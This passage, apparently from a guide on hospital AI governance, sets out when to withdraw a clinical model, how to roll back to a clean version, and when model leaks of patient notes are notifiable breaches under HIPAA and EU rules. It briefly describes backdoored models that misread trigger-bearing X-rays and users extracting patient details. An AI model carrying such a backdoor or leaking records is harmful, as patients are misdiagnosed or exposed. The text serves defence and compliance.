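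The hospital should decide in advance what will make it withdraw a model, because the people who rely on the model will have good reasons to keep it running. It should withdraw the model if it confirms a backdoor or even one case of a user extracting a patient's details. If accuracy falls without explanation, the hospital may need to withdraw the model only for the affected scanner or patient group. Staff also need a way to work without the model. For example, if the X-ray model sets the reading order, radiologists could go back to reading by urgency and time of arrival.

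After withdrawing a model, the hospital can return to a clean version as follows:

1. Staff save the current weights, training data and logs before anyone changes them.
2. They restore or retrain a clean version, as described for data poisoning.
3. They repeat the original tests on it, and add one for the fault they found.
4. They look for patients whom the faulty version may have harmed. If it read 40 X-rays a day for 90 days, that means 3,600 X-rays, and a radiologist can start with those that contain the trigger and that the model called normal.

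Withdrawing a model that leaks stops further queries to it, but has no effect on copies of its weights or on synthetic data already released.

### When a leak is a notifiable breach

HIPAA's breach rules do not mention models, so a hospital has to apply the general definition. A use or disclosure that the privacy rules do not permit counts as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that it compromised the information. To assess that probability, the hospital considers what the information was, who obtained it, whether they viewed it and what the hospital has done to reduce the risk. If there was a breach, the hospital must notify the patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it.

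If an employee types in a neighbour's name and the model returns an HIV diagnosis from the neighbour's notes, that is very likely a breach, just as if the employee had opened the chart. If an authorised tester gets the same answer during an audit, it probably isn't a breach, because the rules exempt good-faith access by staff doing their jobs. The hospital should then search its logs for anyone else who asked the same question.

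If a hospital posts its fine-tuned model's weights online and later finds that the model reproduces patient notes, it can't tell who downloaded the weights or what they extracted. The hospital would struggle to show a low probability of compromise, so it should probably notify the patients whose notes can be extracted.

A patient can also be exposed without anyone having a duty to notify them. HIPAA does not protect properly de-identified records, so its breach rules may not apply if a developer trained only on such records, even if a membership attack later identifies a real person. In the EU, organisations generally must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If a model is not anonymous by the European Data Protection Board's standard, the theft of its weights alone could be such a breach.
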